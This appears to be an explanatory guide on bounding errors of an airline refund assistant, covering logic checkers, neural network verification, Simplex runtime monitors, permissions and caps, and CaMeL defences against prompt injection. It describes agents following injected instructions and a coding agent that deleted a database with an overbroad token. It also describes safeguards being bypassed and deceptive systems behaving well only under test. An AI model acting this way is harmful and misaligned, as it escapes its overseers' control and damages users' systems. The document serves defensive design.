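The assumed checker removes 99% of the wrong payments, but the remaining ten in 10,000 is still ten times the airline's target. If only one wrong answer in ten causes a wrong payment, as in earlier calculations, about one in 10,000 remains. The airline would then just meet its target, with staff handling 46% of all requests.

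Amazon's software passes about a fifth as many wrong payments as the model acting as judge, mostly because it passes only about a quarter as many requests overall. The error rates among the requests each one passes are fairly close.

If every accepted wrong answer causes a wrong payment, the airline needs a checker that accepts no more than about 0.1% of wrong answers. To show with 95% confidence that a checker meets this limit, the airline would have to test it on about 2,900 wrong answers and find that it accepts none. The assistant produces that many in a month, but somebody would have to identify them.

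An assistant can also use the solver's explanation to revise a rejected answer, which reduces the work for staff. On policies from six businesses, Amazon's software accepted 9% of answers before revision and 46% after three rounds. These figures measure acceptance by the software, not correctness confirmed by people. Each revision also gives a wrong answer another chance to be accepted. If each check has an independent 1% chance of accepting a wrong answer, an answer that stays wrong through the first check and three revisions has about a 4% chance of being accepted.

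The solver cannot catch a misread fare type, because it takes its premises from the text it receives. The airline can prevent this particular mistake by taking the fare type from its booking database.

### How often translations are wrong

A bad translation can still produce the expected verdict. If a model turns "at least five hours" into "at most five hours", a passenger delayed by exactly five hours gets a refund either way. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) therefore compare a translation with a trusted reference. The solver searches for a case in which the translation is true and the reference false, and then for the reverse. If neither exists, the two are equivalent.

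The two translations of the refund clause fail this test. Whenever A is true, B is true. But an airline that refuses a refund to a passenger who travelled after a six-hour delay complies with B and breaks A.

Ordinary sentences often have more than one acceptable meaning, so *FOL-Proof* (2026) counts a translation as faithful if it is equivalent to at least one admissible reading. Its checker can certify a translation, report that it found no matching reading, or abstain. By this standard, A and B could both be faithful to Ryanair's clause, although they lead to different payments.

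In use there is normally no reference, so a system has to estimate whether a translation is faithful. Singh and colleagues tested ways of doing this on 950 translations that language models had written. Of these, 260 ran without errors and gave the expected verdict but did not match the reference. (This is the make-up of a test set, not an estimate of how often it happens in use.) They measured discrimination, for which 0.5 is chance:

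- The solver's verdict scored 0.5, because it is the same for the good and bad translations.
- Translating the formula back into English and comparing it with the original scored 0.578, on a smaller set.
- Agreement among five translations scored 0.863.
- A language model trained on examples that a solver had labelled scored 0.961.

The third result supports Amazon's use of several translations, though several of these researchers also worked at AWS. Translating back had a weak result but may still be useful in other ways. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) uses it to find which translation step failed, then repairs only that step.

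Translation errors may be most common in incorrect answers, where they do the most harm. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates students' linear algebra proofs into Lean and checks each step. Experts found that it had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps (under 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). In 12 cases, the student's mistake prevented the Lean statement from compiling, so the model corrected the mistake, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong.

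If policy translation works the same way, a test of mostly right answers will make a checker look safer than it is. A model might turn "refundable up to 90 days after the flight" into the correct 60 days, and the solver would then approve an answer the assistant never gave. LeanSide shows students its interpretation of each step so they can catch such changes. It also rejected 4% of the correct steps it had translated faithfully.

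Some published error rates for translation into logic count only syntax errors, but a program with valid syntax can still express the wrong rule. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) translates each step of a model's reasoning in two ways and compares the results to separate translation errors from reasoning errors. Its translation error rate, which counts only faulty syntax, fell from 20.1% to almost zero over three rounds of feedback.

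How well translation works also depends on how the source text is written. In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) had five language models, mostly small and inexpensive ones, translate whole logic problems for a theorem prover. The final answers were right 97.2% of the time on ProofWriter, a comparatively easy set, but only 77.5% on FOLIO, which experts wrote in more natural language, and 71.5% on ProverQA, which needs long chains of reasoning. Some faulty translations may still have led to the right answer, in which case translation errors were more common than these figures suggest. When the prover checked the model's reasoning one step at a time and settled only the cases the model had left uncertain, accuracy rose to 88.4% on FOLIO and 78.8% on ProverQA.

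### Missing rules

A solver cannot apply a rule that the translation left out. If the missing rule grants a refund, the verdict is undecided and a person can step in. If the missing rule is an exception, such as "no refunds on promotional fares", the solver may mark a wrong refund as valid, because the general rule still allows it.

AWS gives users a report that links each rule to statements in the source document and scores how much of the document the rules cover. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) reports that automatic translation covered more of a medical agent's 88-rule policy than earlier researchers had by hand, who wrote checks for 23 of the rules. However, coverage does not show that each translated rule has the right meaning.

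A policy can also omit a relevant fact. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims that a fake doctor's note allows late homework. The software might mark the claim as valid if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine. Similarly, a refund policy needs a variable for whether the death certificate supporting a bereavement claim is genuine.

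### Contradictory rules

Ryanair's policy first rules out refunds for passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and lists exceptions later. The automatic translation of An and colleagues missed the connection and produced two rules:

- (flightOperated and not travelled) → not refundable
- deniedBoarding → refundable.

Both rules can hold at once as long as nobody is denied boarding on a flight that operates, so a check of the rules alone can miss the conflict. The conflict appears when a passenger who was denied boarding on such a flight asks for a refund. The software then reports the case as impossible and identifies the two rules. A person can fix the first rule by adding "and not deniedBoarding" to its conditions.

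A solver without this safeguard can approve wrong answers, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. If no case satisfies the rules and premises, then no case satisfies them while making the conclusion false, so a simple test would call every conclusion valid, including a million-dollar refund. Canoğlu and Qara saw this happen when their prover tried to settle uncertain cases. It got 326 right and 52 wrong, and 41 of the 52 errors came from contradictory translations. One cause was translating "either … or" as allowing both options when the sentence allowed only one.

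Other logics keep a contradiction from affecting unrelated conclusions. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) applied one to a collection of medication-safety statements. The system found 92 contradictions, including an inference that opioids are not addictive, and could still reason about the rest. For an airline, this would keep a conflict over denied boarding from affecting conclusions about ordinary cancellations, but a person would still have to resolve the conflict.

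### Questions that no rule settles

Some cases remain undecided even when the translation into logic is perfect. An and colleagues found that Ryanair's policy was unclear about a death on the day of travel, as opposed to before it. Nihill reports in *AWS’s Automated Reasoning Group has a way to fight AI hallucinations* that Byron Cook, who leads the group, acknowledged that the method is less helpful in ambiguous situations.

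Vague words are harder to spot than gaps. If a policy allows refunds in "exceptional circumstances", the translation may contain a true-or-false variable with that name. A language model then has to classify a cancelled wedding as exceptional or not, and the solver treats that classification as a fact, so the verdict will look as certain as one based on a date.

An airline can look for such wording before it starts using the checker. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system that translates requirements for medical devices several times and uses disagreement between the translations to find ambiguity. Translating the refund policy this way might produce both readings of the five-hour clause. The airline could then rewrite the clause to state whether passengers who travelled qualify, which would also settle the question for customers and staff.

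## Proving properties of the neural network itself

A logic solver or proof checker examines a model's answers one at a time, after the model produces them. An engineer can also try to prove that the network has a certain property before anyone uses it. The engineer specifies the property and a range of inputs, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the range. Such ranges usually contain infinitely many inputs, so testing could not cover them all.

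Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, give robustness to small changes as a standard example. A network f is robust around an input x* if, for every input x,

distance(x*, x) ≤ ε implies f(x) = f(x*),

where ε is the largest change the engineer wants to allow for. An input that breaks this rule is an adversarial example. Another common property is monotonicity. An airline might want proof that a network estimating the risk of fraud never lowers its estimate when the requested refund goes up.

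### A network small enough to check by hand

Each neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds them up to get a number z, and applies a simple function to z. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Consider a network with two such neurons and two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1:

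output = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a).

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1. The simplest method is bound propagation, which works out the range of each neuron in turn. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, the first neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, and so does the second's. Their sum is therefore at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows for both neurons reaching 1 together, which would require a to be both larger and smaller than b.

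Branching removes the impossible combination by treating the cases separately. If a ≥ b, the second neuron is 0 and the output is a − b, which is at most 1. If a < b, the first neuron is 0 and the output is b − a, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

If the limit had been 0.9, the same analysis would have found a counterexample at a = 1, b = 0. Only 1% of inputs give an output above 0.9, so 100 random tests would all miss the violation about 37% of the time.

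Splitting on a neuron doubles the number of cases, because the neuron can be on (z is positive) or off. With n neurons there can be 2^n cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 neurons. Many splits are unnecessary. If a were always above 0.6 and b always below 0.4, the first neuron would always be on and the second always off, so neither would need a split.

Better bounds also save splits. Modern verifiers bound a neuron with a straight line instead of a fixed number. For z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never more than (z + 1)/2, so the output is at most

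(a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1.

This proves the property without branching, because the lines capture how both neurons depend on a and b. In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines and the true values add up, so the verifier has to branch again.

### The hardness result and ACAS Xu

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but no known algorithm can always quickly find a counterexample or show that none exists. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm is possible.

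Verification is hard because a neural network can encode a logic puzzle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of random puzzles with up to 100 true-or-false variables, converted into ReLU networks. A counterexample exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution.

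The result concerns the worst case, and real networks can be easier to verify. The Reluplex algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It looks for a counterexample by assigning values to all the neurons, some of which may break the max(0, z) rule at first, and then repairing those values one by one. It only occasionally splits a neuron into cases.

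Earlier specialised tools could handle about 10 to 20 neurons in a single layer. Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons, from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and outputs either advice to turn or "clear of conflict". The researchers proved, for instance, that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never does if the intruder is close and on a collision course.

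ACAS Xu is unusually well suited to verification. Its inputs are physical quantities, so engineers can describe a dangerous situation as a range of numbers.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that has compared neural network verifiers since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 16 sets of problems in its main track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 there were 11 teams and 24 sets, with 3,373 problems in all.

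The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branching. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It solved every problem in one set with very small networks, which made up nearly a third of the total, and 91% of the rest. The table shows its results on six of the sets.

| Task of the network | Parameters | Problems | Solved |
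|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Classifying sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Classifying photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Classifying small images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 80% |
| Classifying small images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

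Some of the ACAS Xu problems originally took days, and a few never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. On the traffic sign problems, tools found counterexamples, but no tool proved a property.

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. VGGNet-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers have the same basic design as language models but only two or three layers, and the winner still failed on more than a third of their problems. The competition's designers also chose problems in different ways, and for the transformers they had removed the images that a simple method could already verify.

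They had also removed most of the transformer problems with counterexamples, so a faulty tool that declared every property proved would have got full marks. One tool, ACT, reported 200 proofs out of 200, but Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other sets. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 100,000 times as large as these transformers, so these results don't give an airline a way to verify the model in its refund assistant.

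The airline could verify a small classifier that works alongside the model, such as one that picks out bereavement claims, using the method behind the chatbot problems in the table. The designers of those problems took sentences, such as questions about whether the chatbot is human, and generated rewordings of each. They used an embedding model to convert every sentence and rewording into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around each sentence's rewordings and asked whether the classifier gives every point in the box the correct label. It did so for only 418 of the 1,080 boxes.

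The proof covers the classifier and the box, but not the embedding model. A customer's own wording may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence a person would write. Xie and colleagues describe the same problem for properties that cover all inputs, where counterexamples are often so unlike real data that they have little value.

### Errors in the verifier

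A verifier is a program and can have bugs. In the 2026 main track, one unfinished tool gave 955 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such results, and the winner gave one. The organisers detect a false proof when another tool finds a counterexample, so a mistake that every tool makes can go unnoticed. One test set therefore contains deliberately hidden counterexamples, and the winner's only error was there. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

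Many verifiers use exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds numbers. An input very close to the edge of a property may therefore satisfy it in the verifier's calculation but violate it when the network runs, or the reverse.

### The price of a certificate

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then makes more mistakes. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no allowed change alters the answer. When each colour value could change by 2 levels out of 255, one network had an ordinary accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0%. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8 levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Some of the uncertified images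 may still be safe, because the verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of images for the first network and 1.3% for the second.

Randomised smoothing gives certificates for networks that are too large for this kind of analysis. In the version associated with *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), the software adds random noise to every number in the input, runs the network, and repeats this many times. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The system returns the most common answer. If the probability of that answer under the noise is p, and p is above one half, then no change to the input shorter than

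R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter what the system returns. As before, Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared parts.

The formula follows from how quickly an attacker could reduce p. Moving the input by a distance r moves all its noisy copies by r. In the worst case, the network gives the original answer only on one side of a flat boundary, and the attacker moves straight towards the other side. The probability then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half when r equals R. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58.

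The certificate is probabilistic because the software can only estimate p by sampling. If 1,000 noisy runs all give the same answer, p is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, which makes R about 0.62. With 100,000 identical answers, R would rise only to about 0.95. The method works on networks of any size because it only has to run them, but certifying a single answer may take thousands of runs.

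Smoothing reduces accuracy because noise hides small differences between inputs. Suppose a network gives one answer for inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 and another for everything else. At σ = 0.1, noisy copies of the input 0.5 stay inside that band 68% of the time, so smoothing keeps the right answer, though R is only about 0.05. At σ = 0.25, they stay inside only 31% of the time, and the smoothed system gives the wrong answer. A developer who wants larger certificates has to accept more errors of this kind.

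The same reasoning works with other kinds of noise. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses a general form of it to defend against attackers who change the labels in a network's training data. But a robustness certificate, like a test of coherence, cannot show that the network's answer is right.

### Properties that nobody can write down

To prove that a network's answer is right, an engineer first has to define "right" in terms of its inputs and outputs. Xie and colleagues discuss the rule that a self-driving car must slow down when a stop sign comes into view. A formal version of this rule would have to describe every possible stop sign in terms of pixels, and anyone who could write that description would not need a learned network to recognise the signs.

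They propose training a second network, g, to recognise stop signs, and then proving a rule about both:

if g(image) = "yes", then f(image) = "decelerate".

The proof is then only as reliable as g. If both networks miss a sign covered in snow, the rule still holds even though the car drives on. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data, and preferably giving it a different design, to make such shared errors less likely.

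### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose proving claims about what an AI system does to the world. The 17 researchers include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Clark Barrett, who also worked on Reluplex. Their approach has three components:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
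- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a guarantee, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee may be a proof that the system never breaks the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does. It applies to the AI together with the hardware and software around it, so it does not have to come from analyzing billions of parameters. A verifier could check each proposed action instead, or the proof could rely on a backup controller.

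Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system. OpenAI's staff and outside testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing also relies on conditions in use resembling those in the test, and a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only there. They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

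For the refund assistant, the world model would describe the booking database, the payment system and what each tool call does to them. The specification might be that the total refunded on a booking never exceeds what the customer paid. If the world model assumes that requests arrive one at a time, the verifier could prove this property, but the proof would not cover simultaneous requests. The airline could still pay twice when a customer sends the same request from two devices at once.

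Nobody has a reliable model of all the things a general-purpose agent can affect, such as people, markets and other software, whereas a bridge engineer needs to model only loads and materials. Writing the specification is just as difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves write that it is hard to specify a complex task without leaving a substantial gap between the specification and what people intended. For example, they want to rule out AI systems causing harm to people, but "harm" and "cause" have no agreed formal definitions.

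One of their replies is that a world model can be deliberately cautious, allowing for more outcomes than can really occur. The proof then stays valid even if some details are wrong. This helps with known uncertainties, such as how long a payment takes, but not with an effect that nobody thought to include. Too much caution also makes useful proofs impossible, just as the loose bound of 2 could not prove a limit of 1.

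For the specification, they suggest either using several definitions of harm at once or defining harm separately for each use. Several definitions help if they miss different harms. Defining harm for each use is more convincing, because an airline, for example, can say exactly what a wrong payment is, but it means giving up on a single guarantee for a general-purpose AI. Their broader reply is that testing also depends on strong assumptions. A written world model at least lets other people inspect and dispute its assumptions, which is a good reason to write one, even though the model may still be inadequate.

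### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme that David Dalrymple set up based on these ideas. The programme originally had three parts. The first would build mathematical tools, the second would develop a general-purpose AI workflow that uses them, and the third would apply the results to physical systems such as energy grids.

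The programme has since narrowed. In late 2025 ARIA stopped selecting a team for the second part. In an interview that November (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explained that he now expected many of the capabilities "to come online soon by default" as ordinary AI development advanced. The agency also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, though existing projects continue. Researchers on one of these, which covers pharmaceutical supply chains, have interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their processes.

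As of mid-2026, the programme now concentrates on the tools and on cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The tools are meant to let large numbers of AI agents produce software and other designs with machine-checked proofs. A funding call open until July 2026 invited teams either to build and verify security-critical components or to attack them. Nora Ammann, another of the 17 researchers, has become the programme's director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser.

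ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* still includes the original questions of how to widen the range of systems that people can model, write safety specifications for and prove things about. ARIA attributes its change of plan to the speed of AI progress, not to having solved these problems. Ordinary software is also easier to specify and verify than a general-purpose agent.

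## Limiting the harm when the system is wrong

No method described so far brings the refund assistant's error rate to zero, so its designers have to assume that some wrong decisions will get past every check. They can limit the harm these decisions do. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) notes that agents' failures range from a result in the wrong format to a deleted production database. An agent that can't delete the database is safer, even if it makes mistakes just as often.

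### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have a standard way to use a controller that they cannot verify. The Simplex architecture dates from the 1990s, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), and has three parts:

- The *advanced controller* performs well but comes with no guarantee. It may be a neural network.
- The *baseline controller* is simple enough to verify. It keeps the system safe, perhaps at the cost of performance.
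- The *decision module* is a runtime monitor, a separate component that watches the system in use. It hands control to the baseline controller if the advanced controller's next action might lead to danger.

The monitor can also hand control back once the system is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes for robots.

The monitor has to act while a rescue is still possible. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. Engineers therefore work out the *recoverable* states, from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe from then on. For a car at speed v that can brake at a rate b, a distance d from the wall is recoverable if

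v²/(2b) ≤ d.

At 20 metres per second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop. The monitor must also allow for what could happen before its next check. If it checks every tenth of a second and the advanced controller could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared in between, the car could cover another 2 metres and then need 25.8 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to brake if the wall is less than about 27.8 metres away.

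The F-16 fighter has a system of this kind, with a human pilot in place of the advanced controller. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The safety proof covers the monitor, the baseline controller and a model of the physics. Developers can therefore retrain or replace the advanced controller without repeating the proof, which makes Simplex attractive for learned components. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace the advance proof of the baseline controller. In one case study, neural networks steered groups of F-16s and occasionally gave unsafe commands,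 but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

These guarantees fail if the real system behaves differently from the model. A monitor also needs a good description of the recoverable states. If the description is too cautious, the monitor will take over when nothing is wrong. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) tries to reduce this problem.

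### Why an agent has no obvious safe state

Simplex suits vehicles because equations of motion can predict how they will move over the next few seconds, and engineers know which states are safe. A car can stop, an aeroplane can circle, and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit. Simplex suits the refund assistant less well because no equation predicts what a customer will do after reading a message, and the assistant cannot take back a message it has sent.

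Doing nothing as a fallback can also cause harm. A customer whose flight leaves in two hours may need a cancellation immediately. Stopping halfway can be worse than never starting. If the assistant cancels a booking and the monitor then blocks the refund, the customer has neither the flight nor the money.

Designers can create safe stopping points by choosing the order of the steps. The refund assistant could do all its reading and calculating first. It would then submit the cancellation and an instruction to pay as one database transaction, which makes both changes or neither. A separate program would carry out the payment later, and the confirmation would go out last. If the monitor stops the assistant before the transaction, the booking is unchanged and staff can take over, though they must do so before the flight leaves.

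### Permissions, caps and reversible actions

In the refund assistant, the monitor would be an ordinary program between the model and the payment system. The model proposes a payment, and the program decides whether to send it. The program can check the amount and date against the airline's rules, either directly or with a logic solver. It can also limit the damage from errors that the rules don't catch.

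*Least privilege* means giving a component only the access its task requires. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database had found a token that gave it access to the whole account. The refund assistant needs to read one customer's booking and propose a refund to the card that paid for it, so the airline can issue the assistant a token that works only for that booking and expires after a few minutes.

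Spending caps limit the loss when everything else fails. If the assistant normally pays out $150,000 a day, the airline might set caps of $1,000 per payment and $200,000 per day. A fault could then cost at most $200,000 a day, as long as the assistant cannot change the caps. But the caps would still allow a $380 refund to someone who is owed nothing. Because they do not reduce the number of wrong payments, they do not help the airline meet its target of one in 10,000.

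A delay can reduce the number of wrong payments by giving staff time to cancel them before the money leaves. The airline could hold refunds for 24 hours and audit them overnight. The delay has to apply to every route to the payment system. Railway's delay on deletions did not cover the interface that the coding agent used.

In a *dry run*, the software lists the changes a request would make without making them. If a customer asks to cancel her outbound flight and the list shows two cancellations, a program or a clerk can stop the request.

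*Staged release* limits how many customers a fault can reach. The airline could first run the assistant on copies of real requests while staff do the work, then give it 1% of requests, then 10%. At 1%, or 10 requests a day, it would fail about once a day, which is often enough to reveal common faults while few customers are affected. Rare faults would stay hidden, since handling 10,000 requests at that pace would take almost three years. The airline should also repeat the stages when the supplier updates the model because, according to Princeton University, an update can change an agent's reliability in ways that its accuracy does not reflect.

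A *stop rule* states in advance when the airline will switch the assistant off. Suppose the rule is four confirmed wrong payments within 10,000 requests. If the true rate is at the target of one in 10,000, the rule stops the assistant in about 2% of such periods, rising to about 99% if the rate is ten times higher. The rule only works if audits find the wrong payments, since a customer who receives too much money may not complain.

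### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

An agent may read a web page, email or attachment that contains instructions from someone other than its user, and may follow them. Engineers call this *prompt injection*. An error rate measured on ordinary requests does not predict how often these attacks will succeed, because attackers search for weaknesses that ordinary users find only by chance. This is why Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, considers a filter inadequate even if it detects 99% of new attacks.

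Older software had a similar problem, in which attackers could make a database treat data as commands. Programmers solved it by sending the command and the data separately. That solution does not work for language models, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. A model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, with no built-in boundary between them, and predicts the next token. He concluded that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated". Two weeks later, OpenAI called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). Attackers have defeated published defences by adapting to them, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes defences that rely on prompts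 or further training as still vulnerable.

David C therefore recommends ordinary software that limits what the system can do. He endorses the rule that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While the refund assistant reads a customer's message, it should be able to do only what that customer could do, such as request a refund on her own booking.

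### How CaMeL separates plans from data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, fixes the agent's plan before any model reads untrusted data. It normally treats the user's request as trusted. An airline cannot trust every customer, so in the refund assistant the trusted request would be the airline's own instruction to handle a refund, and the customer's message would count as data. The system would then work as follows:

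1. A *privileged* model reads only the trusted instruction and writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
2. A *quarantined* model reads the customer's message and attachments. It has no tools and can only return values in a fixed format, such as one reason from a list.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything calculated from an untrusted value is also untrusted.
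4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy to these labels and allows or blocks the call. The system can also ask a person to approve it.

The policy might allow payments only to the card in the booking record. Text in an attachment could then change the reason for the refund, but it could not add a payment to the plan or determine who receives the money.

Writing the policies is hard. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that neither the recipient nor the amount of a payment may depend on untrusted data. This rule would block every bereavement refund, because the amount depends on the reason the customer gives. The airline would have to make an exception for amounts that its own code calculates from the booking and a listed reason, and a customer who invented a bereavement would still get the money. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*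 (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that fixing the plan in advance does not protect the data that flow through it, including data that determine which branch of the plan the system follows.

CaMeL checks each call when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. Their software translates the plan into a set of states and examines every path through them. It could confirm, for example, that the assistant never pays before checking for earlier refunds. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives that path and tries to repair the plan. Because the method assumes that loops may repeat any number of times, it can reject some safe plans.

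### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's reported completion rate as 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a later test in which none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, or 30%. SecureClaw, a competing design, completed 59. Its developers had to adapt CaMeL's code for the comparison and had an interest in the outcome, so 30% may understate what CaMeL can do.

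CaMeL's policies provide much of its protection, but they also account for much of the drop in the number of tasks it completes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a paper by the developers of a rival system, reports another test in which 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against CaMeL with the policies switched off. With them on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

Fixing the plan in advance prevents fewer tasks from being completed when the model is stronger. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) divided AgentDojo's tasks among several cooperating agents and tested five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately. None succeeded when the agents also passed the labels on untrusted data to one another. CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks, but by less for the strongest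 models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, than for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers had switched off CaMeL's policies, so the full system may complete fewer tasks. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers caution that attackers who adapt might still succeed.

Most of the lost tasks needed an action that became clear only after a tool returned its result, when the plan could no longer change. Fixing the plan in advance reduces performance most in open-ended work. When Foerster and colleagues imposed this on agents that operate a computer through its screen, the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Refunds are more predictable because every request follows the same ten steps, so the airline's engineers could write the plan themselves and would need only the quarantined model. Staff would handle unusual requests.

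### Human reviewers make mistakes too

If an airline has staff approve every refund, the staff will make some mistakes too. If the assistant gets 96 of 1,000 results wrong each day (9.6%) and reviewers catch 80% of those, about 19 failures remain (1.9%). If the reviewers also wrongly change 2% of the 904 correct results, they add about 18 failures, and the total rises to 37 a day.

If one failure in ten leads to a wrong payment, reviewers who catch 80% of these errors leave about 19 wrong payments in 10,000 requests. They would have to catch about 99% to reach the target. Two reviewers who each missed 20% would together miss 4% if their mistakes were independent, but a refund that looks plausible to one reviewer probably looks plausible to the other.

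People also tend to accept what a machine suggests, which psychologists call *automation bias*. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer of its errors when correcting them took extra effort or they viewed AI more favourably. In medicine, a 2017 analysis of earlier studies found that wrong advice from decision software made a wrong judgment 26% more likely, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026).

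Airline staff may do better than these results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in the task. All four studies without the bias tested experts on their own kind of work, and three others that tested experts on realistic tasks found only weak bias. But a clerk who approves hundreds of refunds a day may still stop paying attention. Tallam and Miller call this *prompt fatigue* and propose deciding when to ask for approval by how easily the action can be undone. Under their scheme, reading data needs no approval, while a bank transfer always does.

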